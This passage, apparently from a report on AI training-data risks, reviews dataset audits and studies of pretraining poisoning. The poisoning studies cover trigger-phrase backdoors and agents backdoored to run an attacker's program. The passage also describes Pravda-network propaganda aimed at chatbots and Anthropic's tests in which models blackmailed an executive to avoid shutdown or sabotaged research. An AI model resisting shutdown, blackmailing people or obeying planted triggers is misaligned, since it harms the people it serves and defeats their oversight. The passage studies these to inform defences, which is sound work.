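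The study therefore doesn't show that scale itself raises the share of hateful text. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that a developer who wants a much larger collection may have to accept material that a smaller one could leave out. LAION-2B-en records the cosine similarity of every pair, so this would be fairly easy to test by dropping the pairs below 0.30 and counting the hateful text again. If the gap disappeared, the looser cut-off would be the likely cause.

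The two rates imply that the number of hateful captions rose steeply, from about 1.2 million in LAION-400M to about 8 million in LAION-2B-en. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites research on models, rather than captions, as evidence that larger datasets can amplify stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals.

### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that other researchers released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion captioned images. It comes from the same web crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its developers tried to protect privacy with a program that found and blurred faces whenever someone downloaded the images.

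Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool and found credit card numbers and passport numbers. They estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés, or about one image in 94,000. They also estimate that the face-blurring program missed real faces in at least 100 million images. The developers had reported that the program found about 90.5 per cent of faces. At that rate, it would miss 100 million faces in a collection with just over a billion.

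The developers had compared the program with a commercial one from Amazon, which found 93.8 per cent of the faces and made fewer false detections. Hong and colleagues think the developers may have chosen the weaker program because it was free and fast. Users can also switch off the blurring, and the dataset could help someone collect faces because it lists the position of every face the program found.

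CommonPool's developers had warned that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present, and said the collection was for academic research. People can ask for their information to be removed, but they first have to know it is there. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, one of its developers told them that the website hosting the images was responsible. Even if the website removes a picture, copies may remain on other sites or in earlier downloads.

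Models rarely memorize material that appears only once, so a model trained on a résumé may not reproduce it. But the audit shows that personal data can remain in a large dataset after its builders have tried to protect that data. Privacy laws in several American states exempt "publicly available" information, and Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption should not cover everything a crawler can reach. Someone who posts a résumé to find work has not clearly agreed to its use in training an image generator.

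### Public and closed collections

LAION argues that these discoveries are a reason to publish datasets, because anyone could inspect its list and the people who did so helped to improve it. Thiel largely agrees, and told Hendrix that his study was possible only because the data was public. He also said he suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check the datasets that most companies use.

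Releasing datasets and models openly also has risks. A public list of links can help people find illegal images, and LAION's search page could help them look up private information. A company that runs a closed model can block harmful requests and check the output, while anyone who has downloaded an open model can remove such safeguards. These are good reasons to restrict who may download a dataset, as LAION now does by requiring users to state their affiliation and agree to terms. But they are weaker reasons to prevent all outside checks, because a closed developer could let a child protection organization compare image fingerprints without publishing any links.

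Openness can also put a developer at a disadvantage. LAION was criticized because it had published its data, while a company with a similar private collection would not have been. Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but their developers had disclosed less about the training data.

Rules that took effect in 2025 and 2026 require AI developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that has put a new general-purpose model on the European market since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content. The official template requires the company to name the large public datasets it used, list the web domains that supplied the most material, and describe its measures against illegal content. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. A California law,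 AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to post a general description of their training data, including its sources, the approximate number of items, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

Neither law gives independent researchers a right to search the data itself. A published summary could reveal that a company had trained a model on LAION-5B, but Thiel's team needed the individual links and fingerprints to find the illegal images.

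## How 250 documents can change a large model

The illegal images in LAION-5B got there because a program copied whatever it found on the web. People can also put text on the web hoping that developers will train on it. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

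### The assumption that large datasets protect themselves

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors using 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. If an attacker needs a fixed share, a larger collection is harder to poison. For a 15-trillion-token collection, 0.1 per cent is 15 billion tokens, roughly as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

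Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

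The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work at all with 100. The team measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Text becomes visibly broken when the trigger increases perplexity by more than 50, and the successful attacks increased it by more than 200.

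The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, their share of the training text was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The table compares this result with what an attacker would need if the old figure of 0.1 per cent were a real requirement.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Actual share of 250 documents |
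|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its training and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted text between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success depended almost entirely on the number of planted texts the model had been trained on, regardless of their share.

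In post-training, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When the team taught GPT-3.5 to switch languages, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### Why the number matters more than the share

A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which might be expected to dilute the planted documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which would counteract any dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because 250 documents still worked when the team trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Model size was constant in these comparisons, so the extra clean text itself must have had little effect.

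The team suspects that the number of training steps matters. Each step uses a batch of documents, and when many planted texts were packed into the same batch, the model had to train on more of them before the backdoor worked. If the backdoor requires a certain number of steps that include planted text, adding clean documents elsewhere does not reduce how many of those steps the model takes.

The trigger phrase probably helps too, because it hardly ever occurs in clean text. However large the collection is, nearly all the documents that contain the phrase are planted ones, in which gibberish follows it. Clean text can still weaken this link indirectly, by changing parameters that the backdoor also uses. Such dilution makes a model less likely to memorize a rare passage exactly, but the backdoor doesn't depend on exact wording because any gibberish will do.

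Souly and colleagues conclude that if the number of documents needed stays constant, large collections become easier to poison as they grow, because they take in more pages that outsiders can write to. Their experiments support this within the range they tested. However, leading models are much larger than those they tested, and developers often use far more text per parameter. 250 documents of the same length would make up only 0.000002 per cent of the training text of the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, and nobody has shown that they would still be enough.

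The planted behaviour was also nearly harmless, since users would notice at once if a chatbot wrote gibberish after an obscure phrase. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and said that more complicated behaviours might need more data. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training.

### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which the agent downloads and runs an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents only in the pretraining text. They then turned each model into an agent through three stages of post-training on clean data.

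The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, and ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded after all the post-training.

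| Planted documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | rare string | 0 | 0 | not run |
| 250 | ordinary text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | rare string | 0.1 | not run | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | ordinary text | 0 | 0 | not run |
| 50,000 | rare string | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| about 500,000 (0.1%) | rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| about 500,000 (0.1%) | ordinary text | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |

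The 250 documents had no effect in any of the five runs. When poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, agents produced the harmful command in response to up to 92.7 per cent of requests if allowed 32 attempts at each. On a single attempt, the same agents produced it about half the time.

Document length explains only part of the difference from the gibberish experiment. Documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained some 50,000 tokens, about an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues had used. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than in the gibberish experiment, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4 per cent of requests.

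The behaviour was also much harder to learn. A model can produce gibberish in many ways, but the agent had to produce one particular command, in a kind of conversation it was trained to hold only after it had been trained on the planted documents. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, on text much like the planted documents. Hu and colleagues tested their agents after three more stages of training, any of which could have weakened the backdoor. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because the gibberish backdoor worked even in a model with 600 million parameters.

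The results for agents do not show whether the share or the number of planted documents decides the outcome, because the successful runs had a larger share and far more documents. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is about 500,000 documents. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the number of planted documents fixed and vary the amount of clean text around them. The runs with fewer planted documents come closest to this test, but each used a single model and the results are erratic. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, for instance, the rare string worked better with 50,000 planted documents than with 500,000.

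The number of examples did determine the outcome in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which planted a backdoor in an agent during post-training. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples. The two main experiments are compatible because the number of documents needed may not grow with the size of the collection, but can be much higher for some behaviours than for others.

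The agent experiment gives clearer evidence about model size. At the 0.1 per cent share, models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, and success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13 to 93 per cent as the models grew. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, which is plausible but extrapolates from three small models to ones hundreds of times larger.

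### Propaganda written for chatbots

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that no public record up to 5 August 2026 shows a complete attack of the kind researchers fear most, in which someone plants a hidden behaviour in agents, later triggers it and causes widespread damage. There is better evidence of attempts to influence what chatbots say about politics. These attempts need no backdoor, because propagandists want their claim to appear whenever anyone asks about the subject.

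The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly repeat material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. They seem to attract few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for chatbots. Some call this tactic "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. The audit used 15 claims from April 2022 to February 2025, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

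A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its model learned it in training or because the chatbot found it in a web search while answering. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, says that the articles enter the training data. But Sadeghi and Blachez write about the data that chatbots retrieve, and the news site Nukta reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's articles directly. These citations suggest that at least some of the answers came from web search. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would help separate the two causes.

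Other researchers attribute the same answers mainly to a lack of good sources. If a false story concerns a small town or an obscure official, the sites that invented it may be almost the only ones that mention it, so a chatbot searching for the subject will find little else. On this view, the remedy is more reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and warnings about foreign manipulation can exaggerate the danger. The audit behind this view was small and preliminary. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist may deliberately choose subjects that few others cover.

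An experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such text could do if it reached the training data. The researchers trained models on web text mixed with statements that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With clean data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5 per cent of the time. When the planted statements made up 0.01 per cent of the text, the figure rose to 71.2 per cent.

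Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model on clean examples of following instructions. The figure was then 54.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model given the same training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the effect, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for agents. Whether larger models retain more of the effect of planted material may therefore depend on what the material teaches.

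The amount of planted text again seems to matter more than its share of the training data. A model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, 0.01 per cent of its data, and its preference moved by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 280,000 planted tokens, 0.001 per cent of its data, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The models also differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

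The Pravda network could produce text on this scale. If its 2024 articles averaged 500 tokens and all entered a collection of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.012 per cent of it. The actual share would be much lower, because the sites mostly copy existing material and developers remove duplicates. Graf and colleagues also simulated what happens to text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, and estimated that only about 0.13 per cent of attempts would end with the text in a finished collection. An attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the collection, which the team considers feasible. The estimate uses one public set of filters, and the team did not test it on live websites.

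### Defences

A developer can leave out sources known to be hostile. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. This takes little effort and works well against a propagandist who publishes under known addresses, but not against a few hundred documents scattered over ordinary websites. For those, Graf and colleagues suggest filtering visitors' contributions separately from the rest of a page and checking whether the page has gained new text since an earlier crawl.

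Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch nearly all the planted text, but the gibberish experiment suggests that an imperfect filter could still be useful. Removing 60 per cent of 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few. A filter that caught 99 per cent would force an attacker to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through. However, automatic filters always miss some material, and because planted documents tend to resemble one another, a filter that misses one may miss most of them. Defenders can still search a collection again whenever they learn of a new kind of attack.

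Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues almost completely removed the language-switching backdoor from Pythia by training it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. But they knew the hidden behaviour and chose examples that contradicted it. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor could not do this. The agent backdoors survived ordinary post-training at the 0.1 per cent share. The affected models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a good score is not evidence that a model is safe.

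Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they happen. A separate program can inspect each command, block those that download and run unknown software, and ask a person to approve risky ones. The agent can also run with access to only the files it needs. These measures work even if no one knows the trigger or has found the planted documents. They don't stop a chatbot from giving a slanted answer, because a slanted answer involves no dangerous command to block.

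## Stories about dangerous AI and the behaviour of Claude

The people who wrote most of the web did not intend chatbots to learn from it. Their writing includes decades of science fiction in which a computer turns on the people who try to switch it off. Anthropic wanted its model Claude to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but Claude blackmailed people in tests. In May 2026, Anthropic suggested that this was partly because of what Claude had learned from such stories.

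Researchers call behaviour misaligned when it goes against what a system's developers and users intend. Self-fulfilling misalignment is their term for the idea that text describing misaligned AI can make a model behave that way.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic published the first test in 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In an invented scenario, the model discovered that it was about to be taken offline and replaced, and that an engineer was having an affair. It usually threatened to expose the affair.

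Anthropic then ran similar tests on sixteen models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, Anthropic had the model oversee email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The model could send messages on its own, and its instructions gave it a goal to pursue. The emails it read showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut the model down and was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

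These rates apply to an emergency that researchers designed to tempt the models. Anthropic has said it has not seen such blackmail in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying the exercise was meant to produce "visceral" results to describe to policymakers. The tests are good evidence that models from five developers could behave this way under pressure, but they don't measure how often it would happen in an office.

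### Anthropic's explanation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of bad behaviour in Claude. The training meant to make the model harmless might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Training in other skills might have had unintended effects on its conduct. Or post-training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. The paper concludes that this gap was largely responsible.

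Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user, with almost no cases of an AI using tools such as an email account. The blackmail test therefore put Claude in a role that its safety training had hardly covered, while its pretraining text contained many stories about a machine that learns it is about to be shut down.

A simplified formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose that the model's text could come from any of several characters *c*, and that the situation makes some of them more likely than others. The chance of blackmail is then

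$$P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{situation}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{situation})\; P(\text{blackmail} \mid c, \text{situation})$$

In an invented example, a scheming AI character resorts to blackmail 90 per cent of the time and a loyal one 10 per cent of the time. If the situation makes both characters equally likely, the model blackmails in half of all runs. If training reduces the chance of the scheming character to 10 per cent, the rate falls to 18 per cent. Post-training on conversations could make the loyal character far more likely in a conversation but hardly more likely in a company's email system.

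If safety training had mainly shaped a character called Claude, giving the AI a different name should weaken the training's effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 in a related scenario, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. The result suggests that post-training had improved one character more than AI characters in general. It does not show where the worse behaviour came from, which could have been science fiction, technical writing about AI or stories about human blackmailers.

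Anthropic also looked for signs that post-training had caused the problem. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post on the same research, describes a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller Claude model, using mostly safety data. Misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety training had been encouraging blackmail. But because the run used mostly safety data, it cannot rule out a bad influence from the rest of post-training, such as rewards for completing coding tasks.

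The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presents the role of fiction as more certain than the research does. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

### Training on good stories and good reasons

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it further on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. Another language model had written the stories to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. The team then gave the model ordinary chat training and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

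A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In other runs the rate kept falling as the team added more of this material, up to about 350 million tokens. The smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain a little of the trend.

The team also tried a more direct remedy. It generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on just the answers in which the AI resisted the temptation. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

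| Extra training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| The AI resists and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The improvement from 22 to 15 per cent was surprisingly small, given how similar the examples were to the tests. Covering the missing situation was evidently not enough. The results were much better when the AI's answers discussed why the action would be wrong, so the quality of the examples mattered as well as their subject.

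The advice examples are harder to explain by the influence of stories. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model sees no new plots about machines facing shutdown. Yet 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as the largest set of temptations. Good stories, like good advice, can therefore reduce misaligned behaviour even if bad stories did not cause it. Anthropic did not test the cause directly, which would have required training a Claude model without the bad stories.

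Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never resorted to blackmail in this test. This is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new scenarios and found that recent models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes blocked or altered a research project without permission.

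### Four versions of the same model

In a kind of experiment that Anthropic had not run, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and then on about 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The models differed mainly in the text about AI that they were trained on.

The team trained one version on the ordinary web text. For another, it removed documents that a blocklist had flagged as being about AI or about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in the form of news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots, which added about 1 per cent to the total. The AIs in one version's invented documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations, while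 those in the other's behaved well.

The team tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each described a situation to an "AI assistant" and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. That question came from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the dangers of advanced AI. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the invented documents covered situations from these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

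| Text about AI in the training data | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary text about AI can make a model's choices worse. Removing that text cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the covered questions and 18 on the held-out ones. But the blocklist removed news and technical writing as well as fiction, so the drop cannot be attributed to stories specifically.

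Adding bad examples raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they covered and did not change it on the others. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, and the improvement extended to the held-out questions. Those questions did test whether the lesson carried over to new cases, but only within a narrow range, because both sets covered familiar AI safety topics in the same format.

With two options, a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The team also reversed the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50 per cent. The ordinary model's score of 45 per cent is close to that and may partly reflect confusion. The scores of 9 and 6 per cent are much too low to come from guessing. Even so, choosing the better of two written options is easier than thinking of a lawful way out of a crisis, and the models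 were too small to be tested as agents.

### What remained after post-training

The team next gave all four models the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9 per cent for the version with good examples. Most of the safety examples dealt with problems like toxic language and dangerous requests rather than an AI seeking power. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar gap in Claude's training.

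However, the version with bad examples now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect if stories about bad AI simply taught a model to be bad. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. On this account, the effect of a story depends on the training that follows it.

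The timing of the documents also mattered. In further versions, the team added only about 500 million tokens of invented documents near the end of pretraining, instead of spreading ten times as many throughout. Before post-training, the late documents had a larger effect, whether that effect was good or bad. After post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for one trained on them only in the last stage. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating all of pretraining.

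Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by two to four percentage points, after training on good examples. The team lacked the resources to train each version several times, so chance differences between runs may explain some of this drop and some of the smaller differences in misaligned choices.

### Other explanations for the blackmail

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had been told that its scenario might cause the behaviour it warned about. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which the project's researchers wrote before the experiment by Tice and colleagues, argues that post-training affects a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. They point out that Claude, like many people at Anthropic, seems to care more about animal rights than most people who write on the web. They expect that rewarding models for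 solving hard problems, even in fields as neutral as mathematics, will teach them to seek success and power.

This argument is convincing for everyday conversation, which Claude's safety training covered well. It is weaker for the blackmail test, because Anthropic's explanation concerns a situation that the training did not cover. Both accounts could be right. Rewards could make a model pursue its goal persistently, and it could learn from stories that blackmail is a way to do so.

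Some of the models' written reasoning looks more like pursuing a goal than imitating a villain. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model had been told to serve American interests. It reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead. Such reasoning is only partial evidence that the model was pursuing a goal, because a model's written account may not reflect what produced its answer, and scheming computers in fiction often reason in the same way.

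Claude also behaved worse when it took the scenario to be real. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, on the blog thezvi, quotes one of the researchers as saying that Claude blackmailed 55 per cent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was a test. This fits poorly with the idea that Claude was knowingly acting out a drama, but it is compatible with less deliberate imitation, in which the stories had shaped what Claude expected an AI to do.

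The same researcher was surprised that prompts written for one Claude model worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Shared training data could explain this, since these companies train on much of the same web. So could their similar post-training methods, or the scenario itself, which made blackmail the obvious choice for all the models.

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, has pointed out that many kinds of misaligned behaviour closely match earlier predictions online. Those predictions may have influenced the models, or they may simply have been correct. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

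### Tests on larger models

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 of the good documents written by Tice and colleagues, another copy 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third copy neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. They then trained all three copies to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, and deliberately left out safety training.

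On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In a wider set of conversation tests, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither. In a version of the blackmail test, the model trained on good documents did best, but the one trained on bad documents still did better than the one trained on neither. In tests of the models as agents, the researchers found no consistent difference.

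OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could help it learn better behaviour later. If so, raising the subject may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well. The result shows that the large effects in the two-choice questions may not carry over to more realistic situations. It does not refute Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic used different documents, including many about Claude's constitution, and followed them with other training.

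In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can cancel the effect of such documents. They invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One group of documents, totalling 190 million tokens, described AIs that followed a charter of fairness rules and ignored cost. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on these documents, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the most profitable choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

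Replacing 164 of the worked examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The documents had determined the model's behaviour while its later training was ambiguous, but this small share of contrary examples outweighed them.

This is consistent with Anthropic's view that a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training where post-training gives no clear guidance. It also suggests that a few rewards for the wrong behaviour might undo the benefits of good stories. However, the job was much simpler than real work, and the team trained only one model for most conditions. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well. But those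 tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so they supported the lesson of the documents instead of contradicting it.

### How much text about AI it takes

Stories about dangerous AI got into the training data because developers collect so much text. A developer who takes trillions of tokens from the web also gets film plots about murderous computers, which someone choosing a few thousand documents to train an email assistant would have no reason to include. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data. At the same rate, it would flag about 1.4 trillion tokens in a dataset of 15 trillion. Only some of the flagged text would describe dangerous AI, because the blocklist also covered general discussion of AI.

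No one has tested whether a larger dataset makes the problem worse when the share of text about dangerous AI stays the same. Tice and colleagues varied the share and found that adding more examples of AI behaving badly changed little. Ordinary web text may already contain enough of them for a model to learn the pattern. The AI Futures Project is probably right that any one new scenario is "a drop in the ocean", but the whole body of such writing may still be harmful.

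A small amount of text can have a large effect if it is used late in training. The stories that changed Claude's behaviour totalled 14 million tokens, which is about the length of a hundred novels, or roughly a millionth of a 15-trillion-token collection.

Developers could instead remove the unwanted text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests filtering out "AI doom" material, but warns that this could make a model less capable. It could also leave the model ignorant of the dangers it should avoid. When Tice and colleagues added good examples, also removing the text about AI made little difference to how well the model did, at least on their questions.

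## Models trained on the output of other models

Another language model wrote the stories that improved Claude's behaviour, and developers now use machine-written text for many other purposes, including pretraining. According to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), companies routinely train new models on the output of earlier versions, specialized models or competitors' models. A common method is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model. Developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large model.

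Some machine-written text gets into training data by accident, because people publish what chatbots write and the next web crawl collects it. Experiments have found that models can lose rare material when each one is trained on the output of the last, and that a model trained on another model's output can pick up its bad behaviour, even when that output seems unrelated to the behaviour.

### How much of the web is machine-written

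Researchers estimate how much online text is AI-generated by using detectors, programs that recognize statistical patterns in AI writing. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the longest paragraph of each page and left out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

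For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran an open detector from the same company on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from July 2026. The marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrects for the detectors' errors.

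| Pages | Date | Share with AI-written text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly published English websites | mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| New English articles and lists, mainly AI-written | since early 2025 | about half | Axios |
| All English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
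| Pages only in English, old and new | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

The estimates for new pages agree fairly well, although only 10 to 15 per cent of the pages in Pew's samples gave a publication date, and these may not be typical. All the figures are far below the 90 per cent of online content that Europol expected to be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

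The two estimates for all English pages differ threefold, even though both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. One possible reason is that the detector misses some AI-written pages. If it flags a share *q* of the pages, with a detection rate *s* and a false alarm rate *f*, the true share is

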